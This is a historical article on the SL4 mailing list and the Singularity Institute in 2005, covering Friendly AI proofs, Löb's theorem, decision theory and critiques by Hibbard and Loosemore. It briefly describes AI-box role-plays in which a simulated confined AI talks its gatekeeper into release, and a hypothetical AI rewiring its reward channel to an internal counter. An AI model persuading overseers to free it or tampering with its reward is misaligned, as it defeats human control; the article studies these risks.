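# The SL4 mailing list in 2005: debates on building AGI and the Singularity Institute's research direction

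## The mailing list and the Singularity Institute in 2005

SL4 was an e-mail discussion list about how people might create superhuman intelligence, how soon, and what would happen to them if they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, started it in February 2000. Later that year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small charity that meant to build such an intelligence and make it safe. In 2005 the institute's supporters and critics argued on the list about how to design a general-purpose AI, who should build it, and whether anyone could prove it safe in advance. SIAI is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a name it took in 2013.

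### From Extropians to SL4

SL4 grew out of Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for people who expected technology to free humans from aging, scarcity and the limits of the body. Yudkowsky posted there as a teenager. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written more than twenty years later, a fellow subscriber remembers Yudkowsky's posts about "shock levels". Yudkowsky argued that most people cannot think coherently about a technology too many levels beyond what they already know. Level four, the top of his scale, covered superintelligence and the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds take over shaping events. SL4 ("Shock Level Four") was for people who wanted to discuss that level without first having to defend it.

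Yudkowsky had tried a narrower list before SL4. In the spring of 1999 he invited Extropians subscribers to join a list for "Singularitarians". In the invitation, *LIST: Singularitarians*, he asked people he did not know to send an intended first post or a reason why he should want them, and warned that he would turn some applicants down. The first SL4 message followed on February 6, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which makes the list about half a year older than SIAI. In a memoir, a former subscriber recalls that artificial general intelligence soon became the list's main subject, and that members argued over whether such a system would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The former subscriber is unsure which of the well-known names of the period were on the list, so the memoir is better evidence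 of what people discussed than of who took part.

The messages survive in a web archive, mirrored on the site of Wei Dai, a computer engineer who participated in the list. The mirrored pages date from July 2013 and are not exact copies. Messages from 2004 and 2005 show SIAI addresses at an internet domain that MIRI adopted only in 2013, so somebody evidently replaced the old domain throughout. This does not affect the arguments, but links in the messages may not lead where they once did.

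### The institute

SIAI was founded in Atlanta in July 2000, but sources disagree on the day. Timelines gives July 27, while a Wikipedia article on the institute gives July 22. A blog copied that article on November 1, 2005, under the heading *Yudkowsky* (2005), and the copy is the fullest description of SIAI in 2005. It names four staff members. Yudkowsky and Michael Wilson were researchers. Tyler Emerson, who had helped organize a Stanford conference on accelerating technological change, joined as executive director in March 2004 and was the second full-time employee. Michael Anissimov became part-time advocacy director in April 2004 and went full-time in August 2005.

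Volunteers did much of the remaining work, and a Canadian branch let Canadian donors claim tax relief. Members of the advisory board were better known than the staff. By the end of 2004 the board included the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute (a nanotechnology organization), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived.

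The Singularity Institute's income was modest. In May 2004, Emerson (2004) posted a bulletin to SL4, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, in which he thanked the donors of the previous two months by name. The largest donor gave $7,000 and the next largest $1,200, while five monthly donors gave a combined $280 a month. Emerson was also looking for people to match $10,000 in gifts toward what he called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. A challenge grant that ran from July to October 2004 raised $35,000.

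Fundraising on the list continued the next year. On August 30, 2005, Emerson (2005), in *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, offered SL4 readers a signed advance copy of Kurzweil's new book for a $200 donation. The scale increased on December 20, when the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations up to $100,000, a sum the drive reached by the following February. Nearly all of the year's arguments therefore took place while SIAI relied on small gifts, many presumably from list readers.

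SIAI's stated purpose varied somewhat between documents. Its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 gave the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Emerson's August 2005 appeal for donations was broader and less definite, describing a "research think tank" for beneficial AI and "ethical cognitive enhancement". His 2004 bulletin had been much closer to the tax filings. It announced an upcoming software project to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence and described the theory behind the design as nearly complete. It also sent prospective programmers to a page of requirements on SL4's own wiki, so the institute was recruiting through the list as well.

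In the bulletin, SIAI also committed not to start a project with a major potential for existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something comparably final) until it had proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Emerson reported "strong progress" on a formal theory but conceded that much work remained. Eighteen months later the institute still had no full-scale implementation under way; the article copied in *Yudkowsky* mentions only a tentative plan to write the system in C++ or Java. SIAI had earlier tried to begin with the tools. It launched a programming language called Flare in July 2001 but shelved it within a year, having decided that a new language did nothing about the missing theory.

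### Ideas the debates assumed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can reason and learn across domains as people do, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads handwriting. Nobody had one in 2005. A *seed AI* is an AGI built to redesign itself. In a 2001 notice on the Foresight Institute page *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, SIAI defined the term as AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the most important of these because each improvement makes the system better at finding the next.

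On December 29, 2004, Yudkowsky explained why this mattered to him in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He argued that an AI's ability may well plateau when plotted against its hardware or knowledge, but that the curve can look entirely different when plotted against time, because past some threshold the AI is improving itself. He thought a system still below human level might cross that threshold and then "go FOOM", leaving people no comfortable decade to watch threats approach.

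*Friendly AI* was SIAI's name for a self-improving AI whose goals reliably stay good for humanity. Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture he believed such a mind required. By the end of 2004 he considered Friendly AI harder to build than AI alone. Someone who only wanted intelligence could try promising algorithms, he wrote, but a builder of Friendly AI had to understand why each algorithm worked, fit all of them into one theory, and avoid self-modifications that were only probably correct.

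*Collective volition* was Yudkowsky's May 2004 proposal for which goals to give the AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and act on that. The programmers would specify how to work this out, but would not write a moral code themselves. Yudkowsky later renamed the idea coherent extrapolated volition.

The remaining concepts are mathematical. *Bayesian reasoning* treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

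P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

so a hypothesis gains credence to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than it otherwise was. *Expected utility* turns such beliefs into choices. Multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add up the products, and take the action with the highest total.

List members applied these methods to their own plans as well as to machines. In the December message, Yudkowsky complained that people count the same doubt several times. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a coin is biased, and that a biased coin lands heads nine times in ten (the 80 percent is an illustrative figure added here to his example). The chance that the coin is biased and lands heads three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 58 percent. Someone who applies the 80 percent again at every toss gets (0.8 × 0.9)³, or about 37 percent. Yudkowsky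 thought people made this mistake about AI. They granted that it would probably transform the world, but then discounted each later step for the same doubt, until every consequence seemed too unlikely to plan for.

*AIXI* is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No physical computer could run it, since it needs unlimited computing power, but researchers can use it as a precise definition of perfect performance and compare feasible designs against it.

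### The people

Yudkowsky was 25 when the year began, and some of his arguments were against views he had held when he was younger. He had once believed that any superintelligence would inevitably be benevolent, and in the December message he called that belief a mistake.

Michael Wilson, a software engineer in Britain, held the title of Associate Researcher at SIAI from June 1, 2004. The evidence for the title is the Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky*, which describes him as the institute's second official researcher but does not give his pay or hours. Two weeks before the appointment, Emerson's bulletin said that the future development team had two confirmed members, but named only Yudkowsky. The other was probably Wilson, whom the bulletin also thanks for a $200 gift. He was therefore an insider, though at a distance, but his title alone does not make his messages on AI design statements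 of SIAI policy.

Ben Goertzel led a rival effort, the company Novamente, whose AGI design combined several methods of learning and reasoning. He is the clearest example of a 2005 participant who later held a post at SIAI, despite the earlier division between the two camps. In a 2010 piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he recalled that SIAI and Novamente had jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, in 2008, and that he took the title of Director of Research at SIAI while it was helping to pay for the work.

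Justin Corwin worked on AGI at a commercial firm, Adaptive AI (A2I2). His essay on the economic value of AI provoked Yudkowsky's December reply. Corwin doubted that a few people with no money could solve the problem, and wanted an honest way to describe its value to investors. Yudkowsky objected that the essay never mentioned recursive self-improvement, and that people who spend their time answering venture capitalists end up asking the investors' questions instead of whether humanity survives. In September 2005 Corwin, still signing with his company's web address, brought a discussion with Wilson over from a smaller list so that SL4's wider readership could join in (Corwin 2005, *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*).

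Richard Loosemore wrote as a cognitive scientist. On August 17, Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, described a seed AI as an intelligence with an underlying motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. Curiosity would be the default motive, and without it, he wrote, the system "just lies in the crib and dribbles". He described a mind as a psychologist would, rather than as an agent that calculates expected utilities, and this difference recurs in his later quarrel with SIAI.

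Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, made some of his arguments off the list. In December, his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard 2005) responded to Yudkowsky's proposal and to recent SL4 messages about it. He granted that the proposal improved on SIAI's earlier guidelines, which had relied on words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. But he thought it still gave too little weight to politics before the Singularity, an objection he had already made to the guidelines.

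Yudkowsky wrote to the list at length in January 2005, on the four-part research problem that he thought Friendly AI posed, and again in September. On August 21 he also ran his third "AI-box" experiment, a role-play in which he took the part of a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeeper was Carl Shulman, later a researcher at SIAI, and Timelines lists the outcome as a release, as in the two earlier experiments of 2002. Yudkowsky was also busy with other things that year, including a move to California and two chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks. Some have suggested that he posted less in 2005, but only a yearly count of messages by author could show whether he did.

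### Moderation

In February 2002 Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said that it preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. Two months later Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: POLITICS + POSTHUMAN FUTURES*, told Extropians readers that he knew of no way except moderation to keep politics and pseudoscience off a mailing list. As an example he quoted a moderator's reminder that political issues without direct futuristic content belonged elsewhere. He concealed the name of that list, which may have been SL4.

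These messages describe the policy in 2002. Establishing who moderated SL4 in 2005, how strictly, and whom the moderators warned or removed would require dated notices from that year. Loosemore's ban came after the 2005 debates.

In his 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, Yudkowsky argued that online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. He wrote that one prolific and fairly articulate fool is enough to ruin a community, because members feel obliged to correct him, he comes to dominate the conversation, and the people with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first. He thought academics underestimate this danger because tuition fees and grading keep such people out of their discussions. He added that he had often run the server himself and that he usually backed moderators, even when they were his opponents in a list's internal politics.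 The essay does not mention SL4. Yudkowsky wrote it to persuade readers of Less Wrong, the community site he had started that year, to use their downvotes.

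## Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI and its decision-theory problems

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to SL4 on January 21, Yudkowsky (2005) explained what a proof that an AI will stay friendly would have to prove. He began with the idea of a technical model, which he had introduced in an earlier essay. Such a model puts most of its probability on a tiny share of the possible outcomes. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between 19 and 20 degrees is technical in this sense, unlike a forecast of "changeable weather".

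For Friendliness, Yudkowsky wanted an accurate, well-tested technical model of the AI that assigned essentially all its probability to friendly outcomes, given the starting code, the starting data and chips that behaved as their designer had promised. He also wanted the AI's designers to quantify hardware errors and ensure that a single flipped bit could not destroy the system. His precedent was *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's book on molecular machinery, in which Drexler designed a logic unit that had a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴ despite its unreliable parts.

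The AI would supply the assurance by verifying its own code against the model. Yudkowsky therefore defined Friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An invariant is a property that the system keeps through every change it makes to itself. If the first version has the property, and every version that has it installs only successors that also have it, then all later versions have it.

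A proof of this kind is only as useful as the property it establishes. Yudkowsky imagined a physical, self-improving version of AIXI that provably kept the invariant "maximize reward channel". Its programmers think of the reward channel as a big green button that they press when the machine does well. The machine might alter the channel so that it refers to an internal counter, which the machine can increment without limit. The counter still fits the formal definition, so the theorem holds but is useless to the programmers. Even if the channel's meaning stayed fixed, an AIXI that worked exactly as Hutter specified would reshape everything within its reach to keep the channel at its maximum, with no regard for human lives.

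Yudkowsky therefore divided Friendly AI into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants precisely enough that someone can prove a self-improving optimizer stays within them.
2. Given an invariant, design an optimizer that proves it follows that invariant.
3. Devise a framework and a formal procedure for translating a human intention, such as "implement the collective volition of humankind", into an invariant.
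4. Intend something good.

Yudkowsky said he was still trying to figure out the translation problem. He wanted the AI to treat its programmers' fallible intelligence as part of the process that had produced it, and to report anything in that process that a human would call a mistake, so that he would not have to type in an invariant and hope it matched what he had pictured. Here he would settle for a probability of, say, 90 percent. That is a large concession, because confidence in the whole cannot exceed confidence that the invariant means what the programmers intended, however close to certainty the proof about the code comes.

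### Why a small error rate is not enough

Proof may seem an extravagant demand when engineers elsewhere live with low failure rates. The difficulty is the number of changes. As an illustration (the figures are not Yudkowsky's), suppose that each self-modification carries a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, and that the failures are independent. The chance of surviving a million modifications is

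(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 percent. To bring it up to 99 percent, the designers would have to cut the risk per change to about one in a hundred million.

In October 2004 a list member, Michael Roy Ames, had suggested doing without full proof. He wrote that people accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on, and that an AI's designer can make the permitted doubt as small as desired. He also thought an AI should test its improvements against the real world, as scientists test ideas. Limiting the total risk this way is mathematically possible. If the allowed risk is half a percent for the first change and halves with each later change, the total never exceeds one percent. But by the thirtieth change the designers must know that the risk is below about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing cannot establish such a figure, so they would still need something close to proof.

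### The self-trust problem

Ames was replying to a problem with proof itself that Yudkowsky had raised in a thread called *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. Yudkowsky's example was the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program while searching for a proof that rewriting its own code would bring higher utility than leaving it alone. When it finds one, it makes the change. In principle it can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that checks proofs.

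Yudkowsky argued that to install a new proof checker, the machine must prove, for every statement P, that if the new checker accepts P, then P is true. If the new checker uses the same axioms as the old one, the machine would have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that it cannot do this if those axioms are consistent.

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T can prove P". Löb's theorem is:

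If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

Suppose a system could prove, for every statement P, that if the system proves P, then P is true. By the theorem, taking P to be "0 = 1", the system would then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states it, no sufficiently strong, axiomatizable and consistent theory can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves (□P → P), and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove P. This is the same as proving that T plus "P is false" is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. T therefore contradicts "P is false", so T already proves P.

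Adding an axiom only postpones the problem, because each successor the machine approves must reason in a weaker system than its own. Suppose Theory-0 is the machine's original system, and Theory-1 is Theory-0 plus the assumption that Theory-0 is consistent. In a passage quoted by another member, Paul Fidika, Yudkowsky pointed out that a Theory-1 machine could approve a successor that reasons in Theory-0, but that this successor could approve no further rewrites.

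Goertzel thought Yudkowsky was asking for more than the machine needed. He suggested it might be enough to prove that when the new checker accepts P, either P is true or the old checker would also have accepted it. Wei Dai similarly suggested that since the purpose of a new prover is speed, the machine need only show that the old and new provers prove exactly the same theorems.

Yudkowsky replied that Schmidhuber's machine accepts a rewrite only if it raises expected utility, and that speed alone does not. If the machine's starting program keeps pressing a button that delivers an electric shock, a version that runs twice as fast delivers twice as many shocks. The machine can count speed as an improvement only if it already assumes that the program works. Yudkowsky sketched a repair in which ordinary code would have to pass the utility test, but a new checker would only have to reject everything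 the old one would reject. This meant hardcoding parts of the machine, which weakened Schmidhuber's claim that it could modify itself fully. Yudkowsky also warned that his sketch might contain a catastrophic flaw.

Dai answered that no separate test was necessary. Someone could choose the starting axioms so that the only way to prove a new checker useful was to prove that it was equivalent to the old one but faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do that. He knew of no formal system for expected utility comparable to those for set theory or geometry. Proving that a shortcut always gives the right answer was familiar mathematics, he wrote, but proving that a shortcut is *probably* worth taking looked like a new kind of problem. Dai conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements that it could not prove useful. He also conceded that it could not fix a careless utility function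 built into its axioms, which Yudkowsky said summed up the whole problem of Friendly AI.

Goertzel also suggested giving up consistency. A system that tolerates contradictions can reach states of mind that no one could have predicted from its axioms, though he granted that the risks were obvious. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wanted an AI in which one contradiction would not allow everything else to follow, just as people who make an arithmetic mistake do not conclude that Gertrude Stein is Queen of England. But he thought an actual contradiction always signals a mistake. An inconsistent system can easily prove its own reliability because it can prove anything.

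Dai was right on the narrow point, since a machine can replace its checker with a faster equivalent without proving the checker sound. But Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which rejects some classical forms of proof. An AI that could only adopt equivalent checkers could not switch from one to the other. In the January message, he took the limit into account by allowing the optimizer's proof to be conditional, for instance on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

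### Evidence, causes and Newcomb's problem

A machine that judges rewrites by expected utility also needs a rule for working out what would happen if it took each possible action. In September 2005, during an argument with Loosemore, Yudkowsky guessed that few AI people could tell the difference between p(B|A) and p(A □→ B) at sight. Loosemore (2005) includes the remark in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, a message arguing that guarantees of Friendliness are impossible. The first expression is the probability of B given the news that A is true. The second is the probability that B would follow if someone brought A about. The box is part of the arrow and does not refer to provability.

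Yudkowsky (2010) later used an invented disease in *Timeless Decision Theory* to illustrate the difference between evidential and causal decision theory. People who chew gum usually die of throat abscesses, and non-chewers seldom do. But a gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die; among everyone else, 8 percent of chewers and 11 percent of non-chewers die. Learning that a friend chews gum is therefore bad news, although chewing it would lower the friend's risk of dying. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by p(B|A) and appears to advise against chewing gum, while causal decision theory uses p(A □→ B) and recommends it.

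Many people lean the other way on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor examines a person and sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the person to take both. The person chooses after the predictor has left.

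| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. On the evidential reading, the choice is evidence about what is in the box:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

On the causal reading, the choice cannot change what is in the boxes. If q is the probability that the million is already there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The evidential calculation favors taking one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent, so the two approaches conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

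A causal reasoner that could rewrite itself before the predictor examined it would become an agent that takes one box, because the rewrite would *cause* the predictor to fill the box. A self-modifying AI built on causal decision theory therefore has a reason to discard the theory, so its programmers cannot count on the decision rule they gave it to remain invariant.

Such cases are less unusual for machines than for humans, because other people can read an AI's code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmailer who deploys a computer virus that will cost a trading AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million. Once the virus is out, an AI that reasons causally pays because paying is cheaper. The blackmailer deploys the virus because he can see this in the AI's code, and he would not have threatened an AI that he knew would refuse.

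Soares and Fallenstein describe a different trap for an evidential reasoner, in which a scandal may be about to cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly asks it for $100 million. The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. Paying is then evidence that there is no scandal, so the AI pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is one.

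### What became of these problems

On May 7, 2006, Yudkowsky told the list that he had been unable to describe rigorously how an expected utility maximizer would change its own source code, including the code that makes the changes. He wrote that classical decision theory "barfs on this due to an infinite recursion". To evaluate a rewrite, the agent has to predict what its rewritten self will decide, and some of those decisions will be about further rewrites. He was working on a simplified case in which the agent's utility function stays constant, although he thought that people's goals change as they learn facts.

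His timeless decision theory, outlined in 2009 and set out at length in the 2010 paper, addressed part of this problem. The agent treats its choice as the output of a computation, and assumes that anything else running the same computation will produce the same output. A predictor with a good model of the agent runs that computation, so the agent takes one box. The gene in the gum example does not run it, so the agent chews. Yudkowsky argued that on a large class of problems, an evidential or causal agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless one.

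The institute returned to the problem of self-trust with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which build others in turn. The most direct formalization ran into a problem posed by Löb's theorem, by then called the "Löbian obstacle". Technical devices could avoid the obstacle but only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. A year later, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) modeled agents that modify themselves only when they can prove the change safe. It showed that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, such an agent can justify small changes that leave most of its architecture intact.

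The obstacle remains. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that stay consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the 2013 work and replaces exact self-verification with a weaker goal, approximate trust in a successor over a limited horizon.

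In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome. They argued that this approach does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory in a smoking version of the gum case. The theory depends on knowing what would follow if a function had a different output than it actually does. Three years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had written that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals.

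Defenders of causal decision theory deny that winning more money shows a choice to be rational. In their view, the predictor merely rewards irrationality, as it might pay people to believe that the sky is green. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the right choice depends on how the prediction works. A merely good predictor can rely on statistical patterns, and in that case Neal thinks it is plainly rational to take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. The person could not then tell whether they were the original or the simulation, so causal reasoning itself would favor taking one box. If Neal is right, Newcomb's problem gives no reason to replace causal decision theory. Functional decision theory also has other rivals. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes one that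 tells agents to maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. Neal notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem.

The self-trust work fairly clearly grew out of the SL4 thread. Yudkowsky raised the problem in 2004 and co-wrote the 2013 paper about the same theorem, and Fallenstein and Soares compare their agents to Schmidhuber's Gödel machines. The link between the September 2005 remark and timeless decision theory is weaker. Philosophers had drawn the distinction in that remark for decades, so it shows that Yudkowsky knew of the distinction, but not that he had begun his own theory.

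### Hibbard's critique

In December 2005 Hibbard attacked both the plan for a proof and the collective volition that the proof was meant to protect. He objected on political grounds to SIAI's advice that people not fight over an AI's initial design, because it made safety depend on SIAI finishing first. He could hardly imagine SIAI beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon and the Japanese government, and if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project. He cited the case of George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whom, by Hibbard's account, the government had threatened with prison over a 1977 patent application for an encryption device. The prediction of a takeover is speculative, but the underlying objection is strong, because a group could solve all four of Yudkowsky's problems and still be overtaken by somebody who had ignored them.

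Hibbard also doubted that collective volition would converge, because a prediction of what humanity would want is a probability distribution over possible futures, and no single volition need fit them all. Under SIAI's proposal, the machine could decline to create superintelligent minds if volition did not converge. Hibbard answered that this would not stop anyone else from creating them. A volition that does not converge would also give the programmers nothing definite to translate.

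His mathematical objection is weaker. He wrote, correctly, that by Gödel's theorem any consistent system in which SIAI stated its proof would leave some truths unprovable. *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show* (Gaifman, 2000) states that such a system contains sentences it can neither prove nor refute. But a given sentence need not be one of them. Peano arithmetic, for example, is incomplete, yet it proves that there is no largest prime.

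*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) states the limit more precisely. It considers an automatic gate that must accept or reject every proposed change to an AI, and proves that no such gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The theorem rules out doing both, but SIAI needed only a gate that never accepted a bad change. It could tolerate one that also rejected good changes, a drawback Dai had already acknowledged. The paper also shows that a gate relying on a limited test can approve a series of changes that each raise the test score while the AI's true performance falls. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about the reward counter.

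Hibbard then cited the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than a human. Since SIAI wanted a formal proof about its AI, Hibbard thought the AI would have to be based on the proof's system and would therefore also be less capable than a human. But a mathematician can prove facts about a program that does not reason in the mathematician's system. Penrose's argument is also disputed. The web essay *Gödel's Theorem* calls it a common fallacy that the theorem makes artificial intelligence impossible. In 2004, Fidika had described on SL4 a problem that any given computable intelligence must fail to solve. Fidika said this included humans, though Penrose would deny that human thought is computable.

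Hibbard had a stronger case when he complained that SIAI had published no details of the planned proof. The January message had listed the problems without solving them, and Löb's theorem applied to the requirement that the AI verify itself.

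## Richard Loosemore's objection from complex systems

Loosemore had rejected the plan for a proof three months before Hibbard did, and for a different reason. He thought any working AGI would be a complex system, meaning one whose overall behavior nobody can derive from the rules of its parts. If he was right, nobody could guarantee that an AGI would stay friendly.

The dispute began when Loosemore sent SL4 a post called "Retrenchment". In passages quoted in later messages, he divided the people whose work bears on intelligence into communities and described what each understood. One community followed the philosophical debate about consciousness. Another, which he thought the most important for AI, studied complex systems. He said its members saw solvable mathematics as the edge of a "vast abyss" of intractable systems, and found meaningful similarities between a brain and a national economy.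 Loosemore complained that AI researchers seldom knew what the other communities knew. He later said he had sent the post because he wanted the list to take complex systems research seriously instead of scorning it.

Yudkowsky replied by citing his own community, the students of Bayesian probability, decision theory and information theory. He was extremely skeptical of the popular philosophy of complexity, though he made an exception for particular technical successes. The exchange was ill-tempered. Loosemore hinted at "wilful, studied ignorance", and Yudkowsky, after quizzing him on his reading, conceded that Loosemore was "not a complete waste of time".

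### The argument

On September 7 Loosemore explained what he had meant. He described systems of many connected, fairly simple units that each compute a little, exchange messages and adapt to outside input. He said that most such systems behave chaotically, some lock into a single state soon after starting, and a few show ordered behavior. He called this last group Complex Systems, with capital letters to distinguish them from merely complicated ones. Their large-scale regularities often do not seem to be derivable, by any analytic mathematics, from the rules for the units. He did not expect mathematicians to close this gap eventually. It is easy to write down equations that nobody can solve, and he sided with those who believe that many of them have no analytic solution.

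Loosemore's example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules give rise to gliders, small shapes that travel diagonally across the grid, and to glider guns, which produce a steady stream of gliders. Loosemore asked whether a set of equations could take the rules as input and produce a description of every regular form in the game. He thought no such equations existed, even for a system this trivial.

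Turning to AI, Loosemore argued that a designer who specifies the parts of a mind, their interactions and their connections to the world has written a recipe for a Complex System. Even if the designer chooses Bayesian rules for the parts because good reasoning looks Bayesian from the outside, nobody knows whether the whole will reason that way until a complete version has grown up in a real environment. The system might run well for a while on a few tidy pieces of knowledge from the programmer, then gradually seize up. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which seem to fit in any small area but cannot cover the whole.

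Loosemore expected trouble mainly from grounding, the process by which a system connects its internal symbols to things in the world. He argued that AI programmers usually write the symbols themselves and so supply the hardest part of the intelligence by hand. Yudkowsky agreed that this was historically true. He recalled snorting at the physicist E. T. Jaynes for imagining a reasoning robot whose hypotheses were already formulated. But he thought Bayesian theory could describe grounding too, since AIXI could learn to walk across a room.

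Loosemore drew what he called a vital corollary from this. If working AGIs are Complex, an absolute guarantee of Friendliness is impossible, and looking for one is a waste of time. He added that "other indications of Friendliness" were a different matter. He also denied that he was calling AGI impossible. He said he had other approaches in mind, but would not discuss them until people understood the objection.

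### Epicycles and ellipses

Loosemore compared Yudkowsky to the astronomers who followed Ptolemy. They explained the motion of a planet by placing it on a small circle, an epicycle, whose center moved around a larger circle. When the fit was poor, they could add another circle. In modern notation, the planet's position in the plane is

z(t) = c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t) + c₃e^(iω₃t) + …,

where each term is one circle with its own size, starting angle and speed. With enough terms the formula can approximate any smooth, repeating path as closely as anyone likes. A good fit is therefore no evidence that planets are moved by circles.

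Yudkowsky had bet that he could describe how AIXI, given infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. Loosemore answered that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have made the same bet with infinite epicycles and would still have been wrong about the mechanism.

Yudkowsky's main defense was that he used Bayesian inference and expected utility to measure the power of an intelligence, not as its mechanism. He compared this to an engineer measuring aerodynamic lift. Knowing how to measure lift is not enough to build an airplane, but a builder who cannot measure it is unlikely to succeed. In his next reply, Yudkowsky reversed the astronomical analogy. If planets really moved in ellipses, but ellipses took too much computation, astronomers would have to use epicycles as an approximation, and they would find better ones if they remembered that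 the true path was an ellipse. He thought the methods of a real machine would approximate exact Bayesian reasoning in the same way.

Yudkowsky also asked for one example of a technical understanding from complexity theory that would help someone make better-than-random guesses about specific observations. At first he asked for an example from "chaos theory". Loosemore considered chaos theory irrelevant to AI and took the request as proof that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the subject. Yudkowsky said he was open to discovering that he should have studied complexity all along, but that he had limited time and had to choose what to study.

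Loosemore replied on September 8 that the demand missed the point, because his argument was "at the paradigm level". He claimed that a Bayesian AGI of realistic size would have to be a freak among complex systems, with the same kind of behavior in its parts as in the whole, not that an infinitely large Bayesian computer would fail at some particular task. Researchers had studied vast numbers of adaptive systems, he wrote, and had never seen one like that. He cited John Fix's astronomy textbook, according to which Copernicus could explain no observation that Ptolemy could not, and needed at least as many circles. Copernicus could only appeal to elegance and simplicity, and Loosemore said he was making a similar appeal.

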